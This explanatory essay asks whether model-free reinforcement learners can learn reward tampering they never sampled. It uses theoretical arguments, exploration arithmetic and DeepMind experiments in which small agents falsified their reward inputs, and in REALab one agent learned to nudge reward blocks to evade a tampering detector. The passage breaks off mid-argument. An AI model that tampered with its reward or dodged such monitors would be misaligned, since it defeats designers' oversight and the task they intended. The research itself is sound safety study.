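# Whether model-free reinforcement learners can acquire reward tampering they never experienced

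## What model-free learners learn from, and what counts as tampering

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself so that actions with high rewards become more frequent. The reward can come from a piece of code, a sensor that supplies the code with data, or a person who judges the result. If the program can interfere with that source, it can raise its reward without doing the task. Researchers call this reward tampering.

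Much of the concern about tampering grew out of theory about agents that plan, which can work out that tampering would increase their reward before they have ever tried it. Many practical systems are instead model-free learners, which build no explicit model of their surroundings and change their behaviour only in response to actions they have taken and rewards they have received. Researchers disagree about whether such a learner can acquire a form of tampering it never experienced. Some say it cannot, unless it stumbles on tampering by chance. Others expect related behaviour that was rewarded to generalize to tampering. A third view is that the trained network may contain a world model, an internal representation that predicts the results of actions, and may use it to work out how to tamper.

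### The arguments about ideal agents

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), studied an agent modeled on AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every computable hypothesis about its environment and picks the action with the highest expected future reward. They gave it a "delusion box", meaning any mechanism that lets the agent rewrite its inputs, including reward, before receiving them. With the box, the agent can get the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Let P be the probability the agent assigns to the box's existence, and r̄ the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box is worth more than P, and leaving it alone is worth less than 1 − P(1 − r̄). The agent therefore uses the box by the time P passes 1/(2 − r̄), which is two-thirds if r̄ is one half. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision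 of Reward*, reached a similar conclusion by considering what an agent would take its reward to mean. In *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, Cohen explains the argument with a magic box that displays how good the world is, as a number from 0 to 1, and a camera that passes the number to the agent. Two hypotheses fit all the past data equally well: the reward equals the number on the box, or the reward equals the number the camera sees. A capable agent can test them with little effort by holding a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The result rules out the first hypothesis, and from then on the agent's best plan is to secure permanent control over what the camera sees.

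Both arguments need an agent that holds hypotheses and acts on them. In a footnote, Ring and Orseau assume that their agent has already explored its environment and now considers the box as probable as the proof requires. The inequality doesn't require the agent to have used the box before. Cohen defends the six assumptions of the 2022 paper in an essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. The first is that the agent generates hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a human does, and a later one is that it plans rationally about which of them are worth testing. Cohen argues that some tasks require the first. For example, an agent that gets only 50 plays of each unfamiliar video game it faces has to find out quickly where reward comes from. But he says in the Hear This Idea interview that for a chess program, "I get reward when I win" is a far simpler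 hypothesis than any about a computer on planet Earth, and that a program could do well at some narrow tasks without such reasoning.

A learner that only makes rewarded actions more frequent is not obviously the kind of agent these arguments describe. To see whether it could also learn to tamper with its reward, we need to look at how its learning algorithm uses each experience.

### A robot, a bin and a button

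The AI researcher Alex Turner gives the example of a robot trained to tidy up. A person presses a button each time the robot puts trash in a bin, and the press delivers the reward. The robot could also press the button itself, but Turner doubts that training would lead it to do so, partly because of what it would and would not try. Suppose the button is on a table in the same room and each press gives a reward of 1.

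At step t the robot is in a situation, or state, $s_t$ (what its camera shows, for instance). It takes an action $a_t$ and receives a reward $r_t$. The robot's policy, $\pi(a|s)$, is the trained rule, usually a neural network, that gives each available action a probability in each state. A trajectory is one recorded sequence of states, actions and rewards. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the probability of a trajectory $\tau$ as a product, which in slightly condensed form is

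$$p(\tau) = p(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(a_t|s_t)\; p(r_t, s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)$$

Here $p(s_1)$ is the probability of the starting state, $T$ is the number of steps, and the last factor is the probability that an action leads to a particular reward and next state. The robot controls only the factor $\pi(a_t|s_t)$. If its policy gives pressing the button a probability of zero everywhere, no trajectory it generates will contain a press. If the probability is one in a million at each step, a training run of a few thousand steps will almost certainly not contain one.

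Actions that the learner does not currently rate best enter the record through exploration. The simplest scheme, ε-greedy, takes the best-rated action with probability 1 − ε and a random action the rest of the time. With ε at 0.1 and 20 available actions, a robot standing next to the button would press it about once in 200 steps. If pressing it requires five exact moves in a row, none of which the robot favours, each attempt has about a 3 in a trillion chance of succeeding. Another scheme, Boltzmann exploration, favours actions with higher estimated reward, so it neglects poorly rated actions more than ε-greedy does. If the learner rates two actions at 1 and 9, ε-greedy still takes the worse one 5% of the time, while Boltzmann exploration at a standard setting takes it about 0.03% of the time. Designers can also add a bonus for actions the learner has rarely tried. Even so, exploration has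 been a practical limit for model-free methods. A 2019 benchmark of Atari video games included only games that such methods could already solve, which ruled out Montezuma's Revenge, a game that requires more exploration.

### The two basic updates

The robotics textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) distinguishes model-based methods, which derive a policy from a model of the environment, from model-free methods, which learn the policy directly from experience. The term "model-free" describes only the learning algorithm and does not specify what the network comes to represent after enough training.

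There are two main families of model-free methods. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy itself, making sampled actions more or less probable according to the reward that followed. The oldest and plainest of them is REINFORCE. After each trajectory it changes the policy's parameters as follows:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\sum_{k=1}^{T}\gamma^{k-1}\,G_k\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_k|s_k), \qquad G_k=\sum_{l=k}^{T}\gamma^{l-k}r_l$$

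Here $\theta$ denotes the policy's parameters, which in a neural network are its weights. The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the change, and $k$ indexes the steps of the trajectory. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The return $G_k$ is the discounted sum of all rewards from step $k$ to the end. The last factor, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_k|s_k)$, is the direction to move the parameters to make action $a_k$ more probable in state $s_k$.

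Suppose the robot picks up a can, carries it across the room, drops it in the bin and receives a reward of 1. The rule makes each of those actions more probable, along with anything incidental the robot did on the way, such as turning its head. A run with no reward has a return of zero and leaves the probabilities unchanged. In practice, designers usually reduce $G_k$ by a baseline, an estimate of the typical return from that state, so that a run with a below-baseline return makes its actions less probable.

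Each term in the sum corresponds to an action the robot took. If the robot never pressed the button in any run, the sum has no term for making a press more probable, however much reward a press would have brought, because the rule uses only the rewards the robot received.

Value-based methods work differently. They estimate how much future reward each action will bring and prefer the action with the highest estimate. In Q-learning, the best-known example, $Q(s,a)$ is the estimate for taking action $a$ in state $s$. When the learner observes that action $a$ in state $s$ led to reward $r$ and a new state $s'$, it updates that estimate:

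$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\eta)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,a) + \eta\,\Big(r + \gamma \max_{b}\, Q_{\text{old}}(s',b)\Big)$$

The learning rate $\eta$ and the discount factor $\gamma$ work as before, and $b$ ranges over the actions available in the new state. The new estimate is a weighted average of the old one and the better-informed one in the large brackets, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action, as the learner currently estimates it.

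*Reinforcement Learning* works through a small example with $\gamma$ at 0.9, $\eta$ at 1 and all estimates starting at zero. The same arithmetic applies to the robot. The first time the robot drops trash in the bin, the estimate for dropping it there becomes 1. On the next run, the estimate for carrying trash to the bin becomes 0.9, because that action leads to a state in which the robot can now expect 1. On the third run, the estimate for picking up the trash becomes 0.81. Value spreads backwards along the steps in the record. The estimate for pressing the button keeps its starting value as long as the record contains no press. The robot might still press the button if its estimates for everything else fell below that starting value, but it would do so without having learned anything about what the button does.

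Q-learning is mathematically guaranteed to reach the best possible policy if the learner stores its estimates in a table, lowers its learning rate on a suitable schedule, and tries every action in every state infinitely often. That policy includes tampering wherever tampering yields the most reward, but a robot that met these conditions would have pressed the button many times.

The two rules also differ in whose experience they can use. REINFORCE is on-policy, so its trajectories must come from the current policy. Q-learning is off-policy and can learn from any record of states, actions, rewards and next states, including records from an older version of the robot, another machine's logs or a human demonstrator. For a Q-learning robot, "experience" therefore has to mean everything in its training data. The robot could come to rate the button highly without ever having touched it, if that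 data included a recording of someone else pressing the button and the reward that followed.

Learners in both families can use either a table or a neural network. In a table, each pair of state and action has its own cell, and updating one cell leaves the others unchanged until the learner revisits them. Tables work only for small problems. A learner that plays Atari games from the screen meets far more images than any table could list, so designers use a neural network instead, whose weights are shared across all states and actions. Training the network to give a higher estimate for one action in one state changes those shared weights, which can change its output for actions that appear nowhere in the data. An unsampled action still has no term of its own, but its probability or estimated value can change as a result of training on other actions.

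### What counts as tampering

People use "reward hacking" and "wireheading" to mean several different things. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses more careful terms. It describes a reward process that normally includes a reward function, typically a program that turns information about the world into a number, and a mechanism that collects the data this program needs. The process may also include a way for the user to correct the program. Reward tampering means interfering with this process, whether with its code, its inputs or the people who give the reward, so that the agent receives more reward.

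The first of their two varieties is tampering with the reward function. Designers rely on certain conditions, for example that the agent leaves the code alone and does not interfere with the feedback that trains it. An agent tampers with the function when it influences the function by making one of these conditions fail. A bug in some versions of Super Mario, for instance, lets a player run arbitrary code through a particular sequence of moves in the game, and a capable agent could use it to set the score directly. Everitt and colleagues also describe a small grid world in which an agent pushes diamonds and rocks into a goal area. Its reward is

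$$R_t = \Theta_{\text{diamond}}\cdot(\text{diamonds in goal area}) + \Theta_{\text{rock}}\cdot(\text{rocks in goal area})$$

The designer wants the agent to collect only diamonds, so the first Θ should be +1 and the second −1. The initial values are wrong and reward rocks, but visiting the user's tile would correct them. Each Θ also has its own tile and changes sign when the agent steps on it. An agent that maximizes observed reward will set both to +1 and then collect both rocks and diamonds.

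The second variety is tampering with the inputs. The agent leaves the reward function unchanged but distorts the relationship between the data and the facts that matter for the task, beyond the range the designer allowed for. A camera robot that turns its head changes the reward function's inputs harmlessly. A self-driving car tampers if it exploits a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to be at its destination and then stops driving. Cohen considers input tampering the central problem, at least for agents that plan with a model. In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* he calls tampering with a known reward function a phantom problem for these agents, since an agent that does not model the function as something its actions can change will not try to change it. He adds in passing that a model-free agent might treat the function as changeable.

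Everitt and colleagues accept that their definitions depend on which part of the world one reads as the reward function. If it is the program that counts presses, a robot that presses its own button has fed the function a false input. If it includes the person who decides when to press, the robot has bypassed the function and forged its output. The press is tampering on either reading, as it would be if the robot rewrote the counting program or bullied the person into pressing. The definition doesn't mention motive, so a robot that backs into the table and sets off the button by accident has, for present purposes, sampled an act of tampering.

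Specification gaming is earning reward in a way the designer did not intend while leaving the reward process untouched. The robot would be gaming its specification if it repeatedly tipped out the bin and put the same trash back in to earn a press each time. The person sees accurately what happens and presses the button as agreed, but the rule they agreed on was a poor one. Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering from gaming in their introduction, but later call input tampering a specific variety of gaming. Counting every distorted input as tampering avoids this overlap.

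They say that an agent has an "instrumental goal" to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase its observed reward. By that standard, the robot has an instrumental goal to press the button before it has learned anything, so their analysis doesn't show that the robot would learn to press it. They deliberately leave open what kind of agent could discover and exploit such an opportunity, and a model-free learner might differ from AIXI in this ability.

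### Four meanings of "never experienced"

The claim that a learner has never experienced tampering can mean at least four things, and for the robot they come apart:

- The robot never sampled the act. No trajectory in its training data contains a press of the button, though the data may contain plenty of presses of light switches and doorbells.
- The robot never sampled anything similar. It has pressed no switches of any sort, and it has never earned reward by an unintended route such as refilling the bin with the same trash.
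- Nobody ever described the act to the learner. A robot that starts from random weights has read nothing. A language model has gone through pretraining, its earlier training on a vast body of text, which may well include accounts of programs that interfered with their own scores.
- The robot sampled the act but never received the reward for it. It pressed the button on a day when someone had unplugged it.

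If the robot pressed the unplugged button, Q-learning would move the estimate for pressing towards the value of whatever the robot could do next, discounted by one step, so the estimate could rise even though the press gave no reward. REINFORCE credits an action with all the reward that comes after it, so if the robot pressed the button and then binned a can, plain REINFORCE would make pressing somewhat more probable. A baseline would tend to correct this over many runs, because the detour to the table delays the reward. Neither algorithm would teach the robot from these presses that a working button gives reward.

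Whether a model-free learner can acquire tampering it never experienced depends on which of these meanings applies and on whether the learner uses a table or a network. If it uses a table and its data contain no press, it cannot learn that pressing is rewarded, because no update changes the entry for pressing. A pretrained language model that has earned reward by gaming its tests may also never have sampled an act of tampering, but it has probably read about such acts and has practised something close to them. The two update rules alone do not determine how further training will change the probability that it tampers.

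## The case that tampering must first be found by trial

A robot that has never pressed its own reward button has no experience of the reward that follows. Alex Turner, who devised the example of the tidying robot, argued in 2022 that researchers had paid too little attention to this. Turner claimed that training with model-free policy-gradient methods would not normally produce an agent that puts reward ahead of its task. Part of the argument concerns what a capable agent would choose to do once it understood the button. The part about exploration does not depend on this, and it is the best argument that a learner must tamper by chance before it can learn to tamper. Turner later revised the conclusion for pretrained language models.

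### Reward changes what led to it

Turner treats reward as a signal that reshapes the policy, not as a goal that the policy holds. In one of Turner's examples, a person eats pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to the bite, such as remembering that the shop is nearby or taking out a wallet at the register. It strengthens thoughts about reward only if the person was having them. Likewise, when someone presses the button after the robot bins a can, the update strengthens whatever in the network produced that behaviour, such as recognizing trash in the middle of the camera image and reaching for it. The network might also come to represent that the button controls its training. But no rewarded action has depended on that fact, so on Turner's account the robot has not learned to act on it.

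Turner argues that training favours anything that always accompanies reward as strongly as it favours getting reward. This responds to the objection that training favours policies that collect more reward, so it should eventually favour policies that aim at reward. Suppose the robot gets its reward exactly when trash lands in the bin, and the bin is the only red object in the room. Training then favours getting reward, binning trash and reaching the red object equally, and the data cannot distinguish the three until there is an episode in which one happens without the others. Tampering would be such an episode, because the reward would arrive while the trash was still on the floor. Critics replied that ordinary training is full of smaller mismatches between reward and task. If they are right, the robot could learn to aim at reward without ever touching the button.

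Another objection is that training produces useful behaviour in networks that start with random weights and have none. If reward could only strengthen what was already there, these networks would never learn anything. Turner accepted this and reworded the argument to say that reward also builds new computations, but still expects these to be the ones that the rewarded actions require. A learner in a maze that earns reward for turning right at an exit, but not for turning right into a wall, has to learn to distinguish exits from walls. It has no similar need to work out what is stored in the computer memory that holds its reward.

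### What the convergence theorems require

The convergence guarantee for Q-learning seems to count against Turner, because the best possible policy tampers wherever tampering yields the most reward. Turner illustrates the problem with an extremely rewarding drug on the other side of the world. An algorithm called value iteration estimates the future reward from every state and repeatedly updates each estimate using those of neighbouring states. Suppose the drug is 200 steps away and gives a reward of 1,000, while staying at home gives 1 at every step. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying at home forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100. The drug is worth 1,000 × 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 134, so the best policy is to set off at once. Turner observes that if reward were guaranteed to become an agent's goal, a learning algorithm could force a person into addiction in this way.

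Value iteration finds the drug because it starts with the layout and rewards of the whole world. A learner that works from experience would first have to make the trip. For Q-learning, this requirement appears in the conditions on the learning rate. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, prove convergence for a variant of Q-learning, following the standard proof. The standard conditions are that for every state $s$ and action $a$,

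$$\sum_t \eta_t(s,a) = \infty \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_t \eta_t(s,a)^2 < \infty$$

Here $\eta_t(s,a)$ is the learning rate that the algorithm applies to that entry of the table at step $t$. The first condition lets an estimate move any distance from its starting value. The second makes later changes small enough for random variation to average out. Rates of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on satisfy both, but the rate counts as zero whenever the learner does not update that entry. With these rates, the first sum for pressing the button is zero if the robot never presses it and about 1.83 if it presses three times. The first condition fails in both cases, so the theorem no longer guarantees anything about the robot's policy.

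A learner can satisfy the theorem's conditions and still explore very little. The algorithm that Uesato and colleagues analyse chooses a random action with probability 1/n on its nth visit to a state. These probabilities add up to infinity, so over an endless run the learner tries every action in that state infinitely often. But the first million visits include only about 14 random choices, which is less than one per action if 20 actions are available.

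A robot in the real world could not meet the condition, because some actions would destroy it. Turner argues that any sensibly designed general-purpose agent will therefore avoid trying everything, and that this restraint will usually keep it from trying to tamper. In that case, the convergence theorems do not apply to what it learns.

Turner allows that the robot might hit the button by accident while exploring early in training, and that the update would then make it more likely to do so again. Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the robot can predict what pressing it would do, on the assumption that the robot would then decide against pressing it. This advice is needed only if an early press is reasonably likely and would have a large effect, and both can be estimated.

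### A one-in-a-million action

Suppose a policy chooses once per episode between working, for a reward of 1, and tampering, for a reward of 100. The policy is a softmax, which stores one number, called a logit, for each action and turns the logits into probabilities. With $z_T$ as the logit for tampering and $z_W$ as the logit for work, the probability of tampering is

$$p = \frac{e^{z_T}}{e^{z_T}+e^{z_W}}$$

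Let $p$ start at one in a million. The expected reward is $J = 100p + (1-p)$, and its slope with respect to the tampering logit is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_T} = p(1-p)(100-1) \approx 0.0001$$

Because the slope is positive, an algorithm that could follow it exactly would make tampering slightly more probable with every update, until it became the usual choice. The claim that policy-gradient training pushes towards whatever earns the most reward is based on this calculation.

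REINFORCE, however, does not know the slope. It estimates it from the episodes it has sampled, and the chance that 100,000 episodes contain no tampering is

$$(1-10^{-6})^{100{,}000} \approx 0.905$$

In about nine runs out of ten, then, the algorithm never observes the reward of 100. Without a baseline, each working episode changes the tampering logit by $-\eta p$, or about minus one millionth of the learning rate, because making work more probable makes everything else less probable. A tampering episode would change the logit by about $+100\eta$. The average change is positive because the rare, very large increases outweigh the tiny decreases that happen in almost every episode.

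With a learning rate of 0.1, 100,000 episodes of work reduce the probability of tampering by about 2%, from one in a million to 0.98 in a million. A single act of tampering raises the logit for tampering by 10 and lowers the logit for work by 10, which increases the probability from one in a million to 99.8%. A baseline of 1 would remove the downward drift, since working episodes would then leave both logits unchanged, but it would barely change the jump. Whether this simple learner comes to tamper regularly therefore depends almost entirely on whether the first act of tampering occurs.

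Many practical algorithms limit how far one update can move the policy. This makes a single accidental act of tampering less dangerous, but repeated ones still add up. PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, gives no further credit for making an action more probable once its probability has risen by a set fraction, commonly 20%. If each act of tampering raised its own probability by exactly 20%, the policy would need about 72 of them to go from a one-in-a-million chance of tampering to 50%. The first would take a million episodes on average, the second about 830,000, and all 72 about 6 million.

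Supervised learning does not have this difficulty, as Turner pointed out when a critic compared it to reinforcement learning. A language model in pretraining is given the correct next word every time. If it assigned that word a probability of one in a million, the first example would raise the word's logit with a slope of almost 1, about 10,000 times the expected slope for tampering. A reinforcement learner gets feedback only on the action it took, and is not shown which action would have earned more reward.

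Turner illustrates the same point with an agent that has earned a reward of 1 for each raspberry it reaches, while a blueberry that gives a reward of 100 lies at the end of a maze. If the agent never enters the maze, it receives no update towards blueberries, however large the reward. In the softmax example, the slope is proportional to $p$, so it shrinks as tampering becomes less likely and is zero when the probability is zero.

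The argument stops working when training runs are long enough. If the chance of tampering is one in a million per episode, a run of 700,000 episodes has about an even chance of including an act of tampering, and a run of 10 million has a 99.995% chance. The policy is the same in both runs, which differ only in length. A designer who relies on the learner never finding the button needs a good estimate of the chance of a press, and has to compare it with the length of the run and the number of robots that share the same training.

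### Ten exact moves

Tampering often takes more than one action. Suppose it requires ten exact moves in a row, and the robot has five moves to choose from at each step. There are 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, possible sequences, so a robot that picks at random has only about a 1% chance of finding the right one in 100,000 attempts.

Training usually makes the robot less likely to press the button by chance. As it learns its task, it stops choosing at random and favours moves that lead to the bin. If the probability of each of the ten moves in the sequence falls from 20% to 5%, the chance of completing the sequence drops to about one in ten trillion. The robot is therefore most likely to stumble on the button at the start of training, when it also understands least about what it is doing. This gives some support to Turner's advice about early training.

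The result depends heavily on what counts as a single action, though. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) note in *REALab* that a policy may choose among high-level instructions that a lower-level controller has already learned to carry out. If "go to the table and press whatever is on it" is one of five instructions, a policy choosing at random will press the button one time in five. The movements may be as complicated as before, but the policy no longer has to discover them one at a time.

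Kumar and colleagues also consider how closely the task is connected to the source of reward. A robot that moves boxes in an empty warehouse may never come near the person who rates its work, but an assistant that talks to its supervisor all day influences that person constantly, even if no one intends it to. They add that designers can isolate the reward process, as in most simulated games, or train only on data collected beforehand. These measures make accidental tampering rarer, but designers who train on collected data usually collect more with the updated policy, which brings back the opportunity for tampering.

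Small rewards along the way would also reduce the number of tries needed. If each correct move earned a reward, a robot choosing at random would need about five tries to find the next one, or about fifty in all. The figure of 9.8 million applies only when the first nine moves earn no reward.

### What an untried entry contains

Tabular Q-learning shows most clearly that tampering must first be found by trial. Suppose the robot chooses once per episode between binning a can for a reward of 1 and pressing the button for a reward of 100. It always picks the action with the higher estimated value. The learning rate is 0.5, and no later rewards count.

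If both estimates start at 0 and the robot happens to bin a can first, the estimate for binning rises to 0.5, then 0.75, and on towards 1. The estimate for pressing stays at 0, so the robot keeps binning cans indefinitely. It would discover that pressing gives a reward of 100 only if it took that action at random.

If both estimates instead start at 10, far above anything binning can earn, the robot does find the button. It bins a can, and its estimate for binning drops to 5.5. Its estimate for pressing is still 10, so it presses the button, receives 100, and raises that estimate to 55. It will press the button from then on. Designers call such high initial estimates optimistic starting values and use them to make a learner try every action.

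The robot rated pressing the button highly at first only because it gave every action the same high rating before it had any information. If someone had unplugged the button, the robot would still have pressed it four times before its estimate for pressing fell permanently below its estimate for binning. The learner tries the act because its initial estimates are optimistic, and it learns to continue from the reward it then receives. So this apparent exception confirms that a tabular learner has to try tampering to learn that it yields reward.

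Systematic exploration weakens the estimate of 9.8 million attempts. If each wrong move in the ten-move sequence sends the robot back to the start, the table has only ten states with five actions each, or fifty entries. A learner with sufficiently optimistic starting values tries these entries systematically, because it values untried actions most highly, so it doesn't need to make ten correct choices in a row by chance. The difficulty of finding a sequence therefore depends on the method of exploration as well as the sequence's length.

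A test by Uesato and colleagues shows how little starting values matter when tampering is easy to try. Their learner had two actions and received a score for how much a supervisor approved of each choice. The wanted action earned 1 and the other earned 0, but taking the other action also added 10 to the score the learner then read. They ran ordinary Q-learning 100 times, with starting values drawn at random around zero with a standard deviation of 3, and it came to prefer tampering every time. A policy-gradient method they had designed to avoid tampering learned the wanted action in 95 of 100 runs. They attribute the five failures to very unfavourable starting values, from which the learner never explored enough to find the wanted action.

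### The small agents that learned to tamper

Between 2017 and 2020, researchers at DeepMind built several simulated worlds in which a learner could interfere with its own reward. The agents were small by today's standards, and none had been trained on text. The experiments are still useful as history because they show what model-free learners did when they could tamper from the start.

In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Leike, Martic and colleagues trained two agents on grids of at most ten by ten cells. The agents could move left, right, up or down, and each episode lasted at most 100 steps. In one world, the agent had to water tomatoes by walking over them. Each tomato had a 3% chance of drying out at every step, and the agent's reward was the number of tomatoes that appeared watered. One cell contained a bucket that covered the agent's head when it stepped there, making every tomato look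 watered though none had changed. The paper classed this as reward gaming, but it counts as tampering on the definition used here because the agent falsifies the input to its reward function.

The first agent, A2C, used a policy-gradient method with a learned baseline, and the second, Rainbow, used a value-based method that builds on Q-learning. Each had a small network with two hidden layers of 100 units. Leike and colleagues trained both for 1 million steps from 20 different random starting points and discarded the worst quarter of the runs because A2C was unstable. They also scored the agents on how many tomatoes were really watered, but hid this score from them. Both agents learned to collect high reward by altering what they saw, and did badly on the hidden score.

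Random exploration could easily reach the bucket. Rainbow began by acting entirely at random and steadily reduced its share of random actions to 1% over the first 900,000 steps. It therefore made about 455,000 random moves on a grid of no more than 100 cells, and must have walked into the bucket many times while it was still learning. Leike and colleagues do note that random movement explores a grid inefficiently, and that they had to tune the agents considerably before the agents collected reward well. The experiment shows that both families of model-free methods learn to tamper once they have sampled tampering, but not what either agent would have done if a wall had surrounded the bucket during training.

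### Rocks, diamonds and a switch on the floor

Everitt and colleagues used the world of rocks and diamonds for a formal analysis of what an ideal reward-maximizing agent would do. A companion article by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, reports an experiment with trained agents. The experiment borrowed a rule from the puzzle game Baba Is You, in which words on the board describe the rules of the game and the player can push those words around. At first, the agent received reward for diamonds. The board held more rocks than diamonds, so the agent could earn the most by pushing the reward word over to rocks and then collecting them.

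A standard reinforcement learner quickly discovered this. Everitt and colleagues compared it with another model-free agent that separately estimated the future numbers of rocks and diamonds in the goal area. This agent maximized the estimate for whichever object the reward word currently named. It did not learn to move the word, because moving it would not increase the number of diamonds. The standard agent earned more reward, but the comparison agent was much better at collecting diamonds. It could still push the word by accident, and would then start collecting rocks.

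The published code, DeepMind's *ai_safety_gridworlds*, replaces the words with floor switches like the tiles in the formal analysis. When the agent steps on the rock switch, a rock in the goal area adds 1 to the reward at every step instead of subtracting 1. If a rock arrives at step 20 of a 100-step episode, flipping the switch beforehand changes the rock's total contribution from about −80 to about +80.

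An agent can easily find the switch by chance. In the layout that Everitt and colleagues drew for their formal analysis, the tile that controls the reward for rocks is four moves from the agent's starting position. Four of the 256 possible four-move sequences end on that tile, so a random agent would land there on its fourth move about once in 64 episodes, and it would get many more chances in the remaining moves. Tampering here requires the same movements as the task, so an agent that learned to push rocks around would eventually come across the switch. The agent's behaviour fits Turner's account, in which a learner becomes a tamperer after a rewarded accident. The experiment is not evidence that an agent could reach the same policy without such an accident.

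### Pushing the blocks that hold the reward

Kumar and colleagues built REALab, a three-dimensional world with simulated physics, to provide a more realistic setting. Most simulators deliver reward through a channel that the agent cannot interfere with. REALab instead stores the reward as the distance between two blocks in the same room as the agent. A program moves one block to record the correct reward, and the agent reads the distance. The agent falsifies one reading if it pushes that block, and all later readings as well if it moves the other block, from which the distance is measured.

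The main task, Unlock Door, takes place in a large room scattered with small apples worth 1 each. A large apple worth 10 lies behind a door, which opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small ones first. Uesato and colleagues trained several agents on this task, most for about 100 million steps. They counted an episode as tampering if the reading from the blocks was ever wrong by more than 10, and judged performance by the apples the agent actually collected. Unless the table notes otherwise, each agent learned from whatever the blocks displayed.

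| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from the true reward, not from the blocks | 6% | 14.8 |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, value-based | 26% | 9.5 |
| Approval, policy-gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, value-based | 12% | 11.9 |
| Decoupled approval, policy-gradient | 6% | 13.7 |

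The results are averages over only two training runs per agent, and the standard agent's tampering rate varied by about 20 percentage points between runs. That variation is still far too small to explain the gap between 78% and 6%. The standard agent, a value-based learner, went straight to the blocks, carried them to new positions and ignored the apples.

The agent that learned from the true reward gained nothing by moving the blocks, yet it disturbed them enough to count as tampering in 6% of episodes. At that rate, the chance of getting through 100 episodes without accidental tampering is about 0.2%. An untrained agent would move differently, so its rate could be higher or lower. But over 100 million steps, a learner in that room was bound to knock into the blocks repeatedly and receive a changed reward as a result.

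The approval agents show how distance affects tampering. They received a score for how good each action was overall, instead of a reward for apples, and they maximized that score one step at a time. So they had no reason to cross the room to reach the blocks. They gathered apples as intended until their route took them next to a block, then picked it up and carried it. Whether tampering was worthwhile for them depended on where the apples lay.

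The penalized agent learned to evade its safeguard. Uesato and colleagues trained a separate network to recognize tampering and ended the episode whenever it was more than 50% confident. When they tested this detector on a standard agent it had not seen before, it stopped 98% of episodes and missed no tampering. The penalized agent, which trained against the detector from the start, eventually learned to turn back and forth between the two blocks and nudge each of them slightly. By the end, it tampered without being stopped in 46% of episodes. Nobody had shown it this technique, and it was unlikely to find the complete pattern by chance. But each small nudge could bring a little extra reward, so the agent could build the pattern from parts it had already tried. This weakens the figure of 9.8 million attempts for ten exact moves, because a long sequence of tampering can be easy to learn if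 every part of it is rewarded.

### Trial without credit

Uesato and colleagues designed decoupled approval to break the link between an act of tampering and the reward that follows. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out the first, asks for a score on the second, and uses that score to adjust the second action's probability. If the first action moves a block, the inflated score is credited to the second, which is usually a different action.

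Let $k$ be the action asked about, $\delta(s,k)$ the honest score for it in state $s$, and $c$ the error that the moved block adds. The average update is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k)+c)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k|s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k|s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k|s)\big]$$

The last factor is always zero because the probabilities of all actions must add up to 1, so the pushes that raise some and lower others cancel out on average. That leaves only the honest score. The proof assumes that the error is the same whichever action the agent asks about. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that this is often unrealistic, since some actions might inflate their own scores in particular.

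In the Unlock Door task, the policy-gradient version tampered in 6% of episodes, the same rate as the agent that learned from the true reward. Yet it too had presumably knocked the blocks around during training. So even if tampering must first be found by trial, the trial does not teach a learner to tamper unless the learning algorithm also credits that act with the reward that follows.

None of these experiments kept tampering out of the training data and then made it available. The agent that learned from the true reward comes closest, because moving the blocks never affected its reward. It tampered no more than accidents would explain, but it also had no opportunity to learn that the blocks mattered. A direct test would train an agent whose reward did depend on the blocks, keep them behind glass throughout training, and then remove the glass. A tabular learner would have no learned reason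 to touch the blocks, but a network might, because of its shared weights.

Leike and colleagues did make a change of this kind, though with a different skill. They trained A2C and Rainbow to cross a bridge over lava, then moved the bridge by one cell. The agents earned 50 for reaching the goal and lost 1 for each step, but their average returns in the new layout were −78.5 and −72.5. In some runs the agent went straight into the lava, and in others it bumped into the same wall for the whole episode. If agents like these had left the blocks alone after the glass came off, we would have learned little about what a more capable network would do.

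## The case that ordinary rewarded behaviour can teach reward-seeking

The claim that small mismatches between reward and task matter comes mainly from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who replied to Turner. Christiano agreed that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights step by step, will not find the best possible policy. But he expected ordinary training to push a capable policy towards reward-seeking, which means choosing actions because it expects them to earn reward, not because of the task. Even if such a policy had never interfered with its reward process, it would have a reason to do so once it understood that it could. A learner might therefore start tampering without the rewarded accident that Turner's argument requires.

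### Gaps between reward and task

Suppose the person with the button cannot see under the sofa and never presses for a can that came from there. The robot has time to bin ten cans per run, and a fifth of the cans in the room are under the sofa. It earns about 8 presses per run if it collects cans from the whole room and 10 if it skips the sofa. During ordinary work, it will sometimes happen to pick up only visible cans, so it will sample both kinds of run. A policy-gradient method then makes skipping the sofa more probable because it earns more reward, even though the robot has never been near the button.

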